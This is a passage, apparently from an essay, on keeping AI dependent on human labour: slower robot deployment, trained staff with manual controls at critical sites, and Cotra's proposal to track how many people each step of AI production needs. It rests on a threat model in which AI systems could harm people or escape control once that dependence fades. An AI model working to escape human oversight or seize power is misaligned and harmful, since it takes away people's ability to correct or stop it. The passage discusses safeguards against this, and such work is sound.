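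Slower deployment would keep AI dependent on human labor for longer and give researchers more time to learn whether AI systems can be trusted. It would not reduce the harm AI could do through software, and slowing only humanoids would not slow the specialized machines that are also replacing workers in mines, power plants and chip factories. Governments could preserve some of AI's dependence on people more directly by requiring trained staff, with manual controls, at the sites AI depends on most. Cotra suggests tracking how many people each step of AI production still needs, which would show well before robots number in the billions whether that dependence is shrinking.
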